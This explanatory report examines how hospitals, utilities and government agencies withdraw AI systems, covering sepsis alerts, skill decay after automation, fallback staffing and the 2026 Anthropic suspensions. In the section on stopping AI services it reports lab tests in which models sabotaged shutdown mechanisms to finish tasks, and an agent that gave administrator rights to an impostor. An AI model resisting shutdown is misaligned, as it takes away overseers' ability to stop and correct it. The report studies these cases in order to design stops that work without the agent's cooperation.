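Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems supplied hundreds of American hospitals with an AI model that uses patient records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said they were getting too many.

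*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that the alert load had grown, using data from Michigan and three other health systems. Between three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35 percent, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. At the earlier rate per patient, 6,634 patients would have produced only about 620 alerts a day.

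The change may have been a case of drift, which medical researchers call dataset shift. But hospitals had also cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed attention. Wong and colleagues did not check how many alerts were correct. They point out that even correct alerts can be a burden when staff are short of time.

The model had also performed poorly before the pandemic. Researchers tested it on 38,455 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and sent alerts for 18 percent of all stays. By these figures, only about one in eight of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

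Staff probably learned little from many of the correct alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 paper, reports that the model's success rate fell from 87 percent to 53 percent when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Guessing would score about 50 percent. The model had apparently relied on signs that doctors already suspected an infection. Pausing it therefore probably did little harm, although Wong and colleagues did not track what happened to the patients.

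The fallback was also easy, because nurses and doctors had never stopped looking for sepsis themselves. The model only gave advice, but advice can be hard to refuse in practice. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an incident at a Nevada hospital whose rules had made the AI's advice nearly mandatory. A sepsis alert led a charge nurse to order intravenous fluids for a woman with failing kidneys. Another nurse, Adam Hart, refused because the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted until a doctor overheard them and chose a different treatment.

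### Clinical AI that hospitals replaced or dropped

Hospitals that dropped one sepsis alert have often bought another. At Yale New Haven Health, Epic's sepsis alert fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged 13 percent of the alerts, according to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024). After a comparison of six early-warning scores on more than 360,000 patients, Yale adopted eCART, which screens for any serious deterioration. AgileMD sells eCART, and the company's co-founder was the lead author of the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

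Cleveland Clinic tested a sepsis model from the company Bayesian Health on more than 3,330 patients at one hospital, and 13 of its hospitals were using the model by September 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic to expand AI sepsis detection* (2025). Cleveland Clinic (2025) reported a tenth as many false alerts and 46 percent more identified cases than with older tools. These are the buyer's own figures from a press release, and they measure alerts rather than deaths.

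Bayesian Health says that patients with sepsis were 18 percent less likely to die when clinicians acted on its alerts in time. According to Healthcare Dive, the study compared patients whose alerts were confirmed by a clinician within three hours with those whose alerts were not. It did not compare hospitals with and without the model. Clinicians may confirm alerts sooner when the ward is quiet or the diagnosis is obvious, and those patients might do better anyway.

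Epic has also replaced its model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The new model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it fairly well, but its performance varied widely between health systems and it still produced many false alarms. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients and to silence some of the alerts.

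Other hospitals have dropped AI tools that did different work. The cases below come from Scientific American, *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* (Becker's Hospital Review), and *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow, 2026).

| Organisation | AI tool it stopped using | Main reason | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Davis Health, California | Chest sensor that sent alerts about vital signs | No clear advantage over existing monitors | Existing monitors and nurses |
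| Baptist Health South Florida | Online guide to where patients should seek care | Fewer than 100 users a month, and too many referrals to urgent or emergency care | None named |
| City of Hope, California | Commercial tool for improving clinical records | Data security and privacy | A tool built in-house |
| A 2,000-bed hospital in Southeast Asia | Chatbot for rosters, drug information and guidelines | Little use for its cost | Existing hospital systems |

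The organisations made these decisions themselves. At the hospital in Southeast Asia, the innovation team that had introduced the chatbot compared its costs and benefits and recommended closing it. Management agreed and shut it down on 28 February 2025. By Yeow's account, the withdrawal was largely complete before anyone ordered it, because the chatbot had lost its most popular function when the hospital changed its roster software and the two could not connect, and many users had moved to other systems.

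At UC Davis Health, the chest sensors ran alongside the existing monitors for about a year. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, says nurses noticed trouble in the sickest patients much sooner than the sensors did. Running both systems is a good way to test a new tool, and it keeps the fallback in daily use. But the hospital has to pay for both, and nurses have to answer two sets of alerts.

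These withdrawals were easy because people were still doing the work or another system could take over. They don't show what would happen if a hospital withdrew an AI model that staff could not replace. The move to AI tools built into the records system could make withdrawal harder. HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026) reports that Epic's own AI is giving hospitals an alternative to separate suppliers. Buying the records system and the AI from one company also makes it more likely that a single fault will disable both.

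### What accreditors and health agencies ask for

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, advised them in 2023 to prepare to work without critical technology for four weeks or longer. The San Diego outage lasted about that long. In September 2025, the Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance on AI. They asked hospitals to make someone responsible for AI, check tools for risk and bias, keep monitoring them and report safety incidents.

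In 2025, NHS England told organisations to stop using AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the notes, unless the tools were officially registered for medical use. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, an essay by the blogger rationals, describes this order and a case in which human checking failed to stop an error. A different kind of AI tool, which summarises documents, had invented a diabetes diagnosis for a healthy man in London. A member of staff noticed problems in the draft but was distracted and saved the uncorrected version. The man then received an invitation to diabetic eye screening.

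*High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, gives more detailed advice on switching AI off. It recommends that laboratories set limits in advance for errors and other measures of performance. A laboratory would investigate if a limit was crossed, suspend the AI if patients were at risk, and have a plan for returning to the previous version after each update. Such limits would not always reveal a problem sooner than staff do. Across the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, the share of patients with sepsis alerts doubled in the fourth week after the first COVID-19 case, about when complaints from Michigan's nurses led to the pause.

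## Whether staff can still do the work unaided

Every override and manual fallback depends on people who can do the work without the machine. A laboratory that suspends its AI, for example, needs people who can read samples unaided. But people who have spent years watching a machine do a job may no longer do it well. Most research on this problem is about conventional automation in cockpits and control rooms, though a Polish study has looked for the same effect in doctors who used an AI model.

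### The practice that automation takes away

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate every task they can and leave the rest to people. The machine then does the routine work that used to keep operators in practice, while operators still have to handle emergencies, which need more skill.

Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process plants, wrote that manual control skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. An expert who has only watched the plant run for years may control it like a novice again. At the waterworks, such an operator might raise the chlorine feed, see no change because the water takes an hour to reach the sensor, and raise it again. When the reading then rises too high, the operator can't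 easily tell whether the plant has a second fault or the corrections caused it.

Diagnosis depends on knowledge that also fades. Bainbridge thought people retain their knowledge of a plant only if they use that knowledge and see the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Those who ran plants manually sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the plant was behaving, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

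Watching the machine doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If the chlorine pump at the waterworks wears out slowly, the controller opens the valve a little more each week and the reading stays normal. The operator learns of the problem only when the valve is fully open and the chlorine level starts to fall.

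Her paper is mainly an argument, with few measurements. It also treats skill as something that fades as a whole, but later work on pilots suggests that some parts of it last much longer than others.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. They flew arrivals, approaches and aborted landings with different amounts of automation, and navigated by radio beacons without the flight computer. The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument faults, then simulated three faults.

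| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Stay on course during arrival, flying by hand from basic instruments | Missed 1 of 48 times |
| Hold assigned altitudes during the same arrival | Missed by more than 300 feet 5 of 48 times |
| Navigate an arrival, approach and aborted landing by radio beacons | 15 of 16 pilots made at least one significant error |
| Deal with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
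| Deal with a faulty heading display | 6 of 16 strayed from their heading |
| Deal with false airspeed on every display | 15 of 16 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off |

The pilots had mostly kept their handling skills, although only two ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. The main exception was the aborted landing, in which they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the manual set-ups.

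The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude. When an instrument was faulty, nearly all remarked that something was wrong, but about a third did not compare the faulty altimeter or heading display with the working ones beside it. When the airspeed display failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

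Attention may explain part of this. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they follow closely what the computer is doing. But the link could also run the other way, if pilots who find navigation difficult are more inclined to leave it to the computer.

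The study has no earlier test of the same pilots, so it can't prove that they had lost any skill. It also had the copilot withhold advice that a real colleague would have offered. But its results match those of an older experiment that Casner and colleagues cite, in which pilots stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skill, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations declined significantly.

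The skill that fades first is the one staff need to notice a fault, which would be a problem for a manual fallback. A waterworks operator would probably still know how to turn the feeder and use the test kit, but might take longer to suspect that a steady reading of 0.8 on the screen was false.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals then blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The flight recorders, which search teams recovered from the seabed two years later, allowed French investigators to reconstruct the takeover:

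| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot disconnects, and the automatic throttle follows within seconds. The displayed speed collapses. The flight controls change to a mode that no longer prevents a stall. |
| First 15 seconds | One copilot takes over and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 0:29 | The speed on the left-hand display becomes valid again. The aircraft is climbing towards 38,000 feet and losing speed. |
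| 0:46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The copilot continues to pull the nose up. |
| About 1:35 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. |

Nothing was wrong with the engines or wings. If the crew had kept roughly the same nose angle and thrust, the aircraft would have stayed close to level until the ice cleared. They were flying at night in turbulence, their speed displays disagreed, and they had less than a minute to work this out before the aircraft stalled. Later, the aircraft was moving so slowly that the computer treated the speed readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the copilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

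The crew had the minimal information that Bainbridge described, but skill decay is only part of the explanation. The investigators found that neither copilot had been trained in manual handling at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, so decay cannot explain why they lacked those skills. Crews of other long-range Airbuses had similar blockages and kept control, so crews can sometimes manage a sudden takeover. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study also got into trouble when their airspeed readings failed, but nearly all of them eventually diagnosed the fault.

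### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Some researchers expect that the more work automation does for people, the worse they cope when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Linda Onnasch, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Most of the automation was conventional or simulated.

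The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the automation did and by how well people performed, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the number of pairs of conditions in which more automation went with better performance, minus the number in which it went with worse performance, divided by the total number of pairs. Three degrees of automation give three pairs. If performance improves with more automation in two pairs and worsens in one, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

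As automation increased, routine performance improved (average tau +0.51), but performance after people had to take over got worse (−0.34). People were also less aware of what the system was doing (−0.29). The pattern was strongest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, with averages of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a takeover, though the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments. Tau gives the direction of an effect, not its size, so a hospital can't use these figures to estimate how many extra errors to expect.

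Most of the people in the experiments were students working on simplified tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), by Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, reports a test with licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected drop in performance during failures did not appear. The two researchers had been moving towards this view for some time. Their *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) lists automation studies going back to 1997, most of them done in the same Norwegian research laboratory. In a reply to another researcher that year, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not carry over at all.

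Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, because the automation had not failed. It guided crews through a procedure for testing pressure-relief equipment, and it kept working in the failure scenario, in which a valve would not close. One would expect working guidance to help with a broken valve. They also objected that the measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what those readings were. Each condition had only eight crews, which may have been too few to detect a difference, and the operators' own ratings did follow the lumberjack pattern.

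The objection about the valve is the most important one for removal, because a fallback begins when the assistant is gone. The nuclear study is good evidence that automation can help trained crews in a plant emergency, but we can learn little from it about what they would do without automation. The same applies to *Impact of Automation*, in which Balfe et al. found that more automation of a complex control task reduced workload in both normal and disrupted conditions, and that performance was most consistent with the most automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. If the meta-analysis is right about the boundary between analysis and action, an AI model that flags odd chlorine readings would leave the operator better prepared to take over than one that also recommends the dose.

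### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI models can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then did some examinations with it and some without.

In a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

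| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the fall reflects lost skill, doctors who had become used to the AI missed adenomas in about six more patients per hundred when they worked without it.

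However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first three months and 1,382 in the second, an increase of 74 percent. Busier doctors may be more tired or have less time for each patient. The third row of the table is another reason to doubt that lost skill alone explains the results. Trials have usually found that AI increases detection, yet these doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. A heavier workload or weaker searching habits could have reduced detection in both groups, with the AI making up some of the loss.

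The study had no comparison group of centres that did not introduce AI over the same months, which makes these explanations harder to separate. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and a habit of waiting for the AI to mark something might disappear within weeks of switching it off. The result gives hospitals a reason to measure unaided performance after adopting AI as well as before. If the fall is real, a hospital that relied on its old figures would underestimate the harm of withdrawing the AI.

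### Keeping people in practice

The simplest remedy is to schedule some manual work. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Some staff may welcome this, as she knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the plant to manual. The manual work has to include the mental tasks that are normally automated. Casner and colleagues doubt that pilots keep their instrument skills sharp by flying by hand while following a flight director's guidance. Similarly, a radiologist would get little practice at reading scans from checking an AI's marks.

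While staff practise working manually, the service loses the benefit of the automation. Practice also takes staff time. If each of five waterworks operators doses by hand for four hours a month while a colleague watches, that takes 480 staff hours a year, about a quarter of a full-time job. A hospital could leave its AI off for one list of patients a week, but if the AI really does find more disease, staff may miss disease in those patients that it would have found.

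Some evidence suggests that practising manual flying helps pilots keep the skill. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had 57 Airbus pilots fly a 45-minute approach and landing by basic instruments, and found that practice and training had a significant effect on performance. Casner and colleagues found no clear link between recent hand-flying and accuracy, but they tested only 16 pilots, too few to rule one out. Both studies compared pilots who already differed in how much they had practised, and who may also have differed in age or ability.

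Simulators allow people to practise failures that would be too dangerous to create on real equipment. The nuclear industry adopted them widely after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Hall, Joe, Miyake and colleagues (2023) list a lack of simulator training for abnormal events among the problems at the plant. *Novices as models of expert operators* recounts that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required plants to have simulators for operator tests and requalification. American plants commonly employ an extra crew so that each crew can spend about every fifth or sixth week in training, or 17 to 20 percent of operators' working time.

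Cheaper simulators are good enough for some purposes. Bainbridge thought a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators needed an accurate copy to practise fast reactions. Sylvain Boet and colleagues reported in 2011 that anaesthetists retained a complex emergency procedure for at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses.

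People can also learn to pass a training exercise without learning the skill it is meant to teach. Seven of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said their airline training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the rest. In an earlier experiment, Casner, Geven and Kent Williams found that pilots responded well to emergencies presented in the usual training format, but more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies surprised them. Since 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. This addresses the gap in training that the Air France 447 crash exposed, but it will help less if pilots know which fault is coming.

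Unannounced drills are meant to prevent this. Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 by giving one group of pilots predictable simulator training and another varied, unpredictable training. The second group handled a new, unexpected problem better. Each group had only about ten pilots. The test came soon after the training, so the experiment can't show how long the advantage lasts.

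A surprise drill on a live service also has risks. The waterworks could reduce them by starting with a full storage tank, keeping the automatic controller ready to resume and telling a supervisor about the drill beforehand. Hospitals should not run surprise drills on wards that are already short of nurses. But drills that avoid all difficult hours give little idea of how the fallback would work on a Sunday night.

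### A fallback on paper and a fallback with people

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a documented fallback should not count as protection if the firm lacks the resources to carry it out. The paper concerns British financial firms and presents no data, but its test would suit any service. A human fallback needs enough staff who can work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. If the AI replaced a manual process that the firm then closed or neglected, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional", regardless of what the firm has written in its list of AI dependencies.

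One of Shelby's examples is an AI assistant that answers customers' questions. The firm can manage without it as long as its contact centre can still handle all the calls. But a contact centre with little to do is an obvious place to save money. Suppose it has 100 staff and the AI takes over 80 percent of the calls. If the firm keeps only 20 people, they will face five times their normal workload when the AI fails. The cuts will not change the written procedure, so it will not show the shortage of staff.

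Keeping staff is the most expensive remedy and the hardest to defend in a budget, because their spare time looks wasteful until something fails. Services can reduce the cost by giving people other work they can drop in an emergency. Former operators could inspect equipment or train recruits, for example, provided they also return to the controls regularly. Agreements with neighbouring utilities are cheaper, but they fail if the same fault hits all of them at once.

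At the waterworks, a written fallback might be a binder that tells the operator to switch to manual and dose from the printed table. If staff practised the fallback, there would also be a rota, in-date test kits, and a record of how long each shift took to bring the chlorine under control and how long it could keep working manually. The record would have to include the night shift and the newest operators, because a weekday morning drill with the most experienced operator tests only that person's skill.

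Three successful drills in a row show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the fallback works at least 37 percent of the time. It takes 14 in a row to show with the same confidence that it works at least 80 percent of the time, the level at which the fallback often beat removal in the earlier example. At one drill every three months, that would take about three and a half years, and some of the staff would have left by then. Short drills for each shift would provide evidence faster, although repeated drills by one crew count for less than the same number by different crews.

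## Withdrawing AI models already in service

Even staff who have kept their skills must turn off the automation before they can take over. This is simple with a single controller. At the waterworks, an operator turns a switch to manual and the controller stops moving the valve. An AI model can be much harder to remove. It can also become unavailable while its users still want it, as happened to customers of the AI company Anthropic in June 2026.

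### Models inside other companies' products

Suppose the waterworks buys alarm software from one company. The software sends each alarm to a language model made by a second company, and the model runs on servers owned by a third. The waterworks has a contract only with the first company. It can stop using the alarm software, but it has no say over the model and may not be told if the developer changes it. Shelby notes that AI often arrives this way, inside a purchased product or an existing workflow, without being entered in the register of what a service depends on.

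The process that the model replaced may also be gone. Shelby gives the example of a financial firm that replaced its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. If the firm scrapped the old rules, switching off the model would leave its payments unmonitored.

### Six places to stop an AI service

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes an AI model from the program that acts on its output. Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI model to choose an ambulance for each emergency. The model writes "send ambulance 12 to Mill Road", but nothing happens until a program with access to the crews' tablets delivers the order. That program is ordinary software, so the service can stop it by cancelling its password, whatever the model writes next.

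Perez, a law professor, lists six points at which someone could halt such a system. Each of them leaves something running:

| Stopping point | Who usually controls it | What remains | At the ambulance service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider | Instructions already issued | Crews keep driving to the addresses they have |
| Interfaces to tools | The organisation using the agent | The program, which may retry or find another route | Orders blocked from the tablets may go out as text messages |
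| Program's server | That organisation or a cloud company | The model, and any copy of the program elsewhere | A standby copy may start in another data centre |
| Model's servers | Model provider | The program, with requests already sent | Orders in the queue still reach crews |
| Computing hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already sold, because export controls cover purchase and not use | The service has no control here |
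| Power supply | Electricity company or data centre | Effects outside the data centre, possibly without a log | Nobody may know which crews had orders |

The ambulance service can act alone at the tool interfaces and, if it runs the program itself, at the program's server. If it shuts down the program first, it may lose the list of emergencies the agent was handling. It would do better to block new orders, copy the list, and give every open emergency to a human dispatcher before shutting down the program. Someone also has to radio any crew the agent sent to the wrong place. No law that Perez surveyed sets out such a sequence.

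Perez acknowledges that the list of six is incomplete. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components, which would have been another place to cut them off.

A stop command also needs protection against misuse. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A false stop on a busy evening could harm the ambulance service as much as a faulty model could. The service should check who is giving the command, using a system that the agent cannot alter.

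Some models have also resisted being stopped. In laboratory tests that Perez cites, some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. In a different set of more realistic scenarios, models resisted about 16 percent of the time. All the scenarios were artificial, and models often treat such scenarios as possible tests, so the figures cannot predict how often models would resist in service. They are still a good reason to put the stop at the tool interfaces, where it works without the agent's cooperation.

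### Grading what a service depends on

Before a service can plan a withdrawal, it needs to know which of its AI components it could manage without. Shelby proposes a five-step method that starts with listing every AI component under the service it supports, including those inside purchased products.

The second step is to grade each component on two scales. Criticality is how badly the service would suffer without it. Substitutability has three levels. A component is substitutable if another model or supplier could take over in an acceptable time, degradable if the service could fall back on manual work or fixed rules, and irreducible if nothing could replace it. The two scales together give four tiers:

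| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create a replacement |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Rehearse working without it |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Watch that it does not spread into critical work |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring |

In the third step, the owner sets a limit on errors as well as on downtime, because a model can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse. Running test cases with known answers is one way to detect this. The fourth step is to test the fallback. If the fallback proves "fictional", for example because it has no staff, the component counts as irreducible. The last step is to add up everything that depends on the same AI provider.

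The invented ambulance service might grade its AI components like this:

| AI component | Criticality | Possible replacement | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an ambulance | High | Human dispatchers, but too few at busy times | 1 at busy times, 2 at night |
| Ranking calls by urgency | High | Printed questions, which take longer | 2 |
| Translating for callers | High | Telephone interpreters under contract | 2 |
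| Summarising calls for later review | Low | None, because staff no longer write notes | 3 |
| Forecasting demand | Low | Forecasts from other suppliers | 4 |

The first grade depends on staffing. At its busiest, the service receives 80 emergency calls an hour. A dispatcher can oversee the agent's choices for 20 calls an hour but can handle only 8 by hand, so the service needs four dispatchers with the agent and ten without it. It has cut the evening shift to five. Without the agent, those five could handle 40 calls an hour, and after three busy hours 120 callers would be waiting for an ambulance to be assigned. At night, two dispatchers could handle 16 calls an hour by hand, which is enough for the 15 that come in. The register might describe the fallback as "dispatchers assign ambulances manually" for both shifts, but it would work only at night.

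The service could make the evening fallback useful by aiming to answer only the most urgent calls promptly. Perez proposes that the law require hospitals, banks and utilities to sustain a defined minimum service, rather than their normal level, when they lose their AI. If 8 of the 80 calls an hour are life-threatening, five dispatchers can easily deal with those first while less urgent callers wait.

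This works only if someone can tell which calls are life-threatening. If the model that ranks calls comes from the same provider as the dispatch agent, the service may lose both at once. With the printed questions, each call takes six minutes instead of four, so 80 calls an hour need eight call handlers instead of between five and six. If seven are on duty, the queue of unanswered calls grows by ten an hour, and on average one of those ten callers has a life-threatening emergency. Shelby's last step matters because each component looked manageable when the service graded it separately.

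The method gives a service a good list of questions but no measurements. Shelby acknowledges that owners must use judgement to set the boundaries between tiers, and that they will find it hard to monitor a model that is accessed through an outside company and may change without notice. Shelby had firms such as banks in mind, and a bank may be able to tolerate a few hours of disruption, but someone in cardiac arrest can't wait that long.

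### The order to drop Anthropic

The largest known withdrawal of AI models from government began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered all US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, including its Claude models. He gave agencies already using it six months to phase it out. The order arose from a contract dispute, not from any failure of Claude in a vital service. Mondaq's *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products* explains that Anthropic would not let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. The department insisted on being able to use the technology for any lawful purpose.

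Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. It was unclear what legal force these announcements had. According to National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, the government at first published no formal exclusion order binding contractors. The article advised contractors to start by finding out where they used Anthropic's technology, which is also Shelby's first step.

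Agencies moved quickly to withdraw Anthropic's products. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services, which had given Claude to all its staff in December, told them it was disabling Claude but would keep their user histories. According to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, about 100 Treasury engineers had used Anthropic's products to write code, and a spokesman said they had moved easily to tools from OpenAI and Google. The same article reports that it was unclear whether NASA had a replacement model for two chatbots, one in a pilot and one still planned.

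The State Department had an advantage because it had built StateChat, an internal chatbot with thousands of users, to work with several models, which made Claude substitutable in Shelby's terms. *US Agencies Drop Anthropic, Shift AI Systems to OpenAI*, a Hans India article relaying Reuters reporting, says the department switched StateChat to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

These agencies mostly replaced one company's AI with another's, so their experience is weak evidence about working without AI. They also used it for tasks that staff could do themselves, such as drafting documents and writing code. The total cost of the change is unclear. Each agency had paid only $1 for a year of Claude under a government-wide deal, so most of the expense was probably staff time spent on moving to the new systems and testing them.

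The phase-out was also less complete than the order suggested. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. Mythos 5 came out that month, so at least some of the agency had started using a new Anthropic model more than three months after the order.

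The six months ended on 27 August. A day later, a federal judge ruled that the government's actions against Anthropic, including the supply-chain designation, were "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). But on 4 September Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the designation still stood, although the commerce secretary had suggested that Anthropic and Trump were now "in tune" (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). An agency that had already removed Claude would in any case need a new contract and new testing to bring it back.

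### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*; Perez). One, Fable 5, had been open to the public for three days. The other, Mythos 5, was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

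The government cited national security and a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that no harm had been shown. It trained a filter to block the method, and access returned in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

It is unclear whether the suspension caused any trouble for the infrastructure providers. The effect was probably small, because they had little time to build anything on the new models and the order did not cover Anthropic's older ones. If they used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their software, they could postpone that work more easily than a hospital can postpone emergency care. A sudden order to stop using a model that had been running in control rooms for three years would be much harder to cope with.

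Even so, the suspension showed that a service might get very little warning. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. An ambulance service that used such a model through a supplier's product might learn of the order only when its screens stopped updating. It would then need a fallback that could start within minutes and last for almost three weeks.

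### A rule for high-impact federal AI

Neither of these withdrawals happened because an AI model had made a service unsafe. A rule issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025 is more directly concerned with safety. It gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, continued monitoring, trained operators and human oversight. Agencies must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet them.

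It is unclear how many systems agencies have discontinued because of the rule. A low number would not prove that most systems were safe, because an agency can also keep a system in use by deciding that it is not high-impact or by granting it a waiver. One ground for a waiver is that a safeguard would seriously impede critical operations. The more an agency depends on a system, the easier it is to make that case, so the rule may be weakest where a failure would do the most harm. An agency with a rehearsed fallback would have less reason to grant a waiver.

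### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied what happens when AI systems cause harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, as it stood in May 2026. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his categories, then used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to process the reports on the other 1,400. Neither model had access to the other's answers. They classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

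In 972 of these, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an organisation:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private organisation | 76 |
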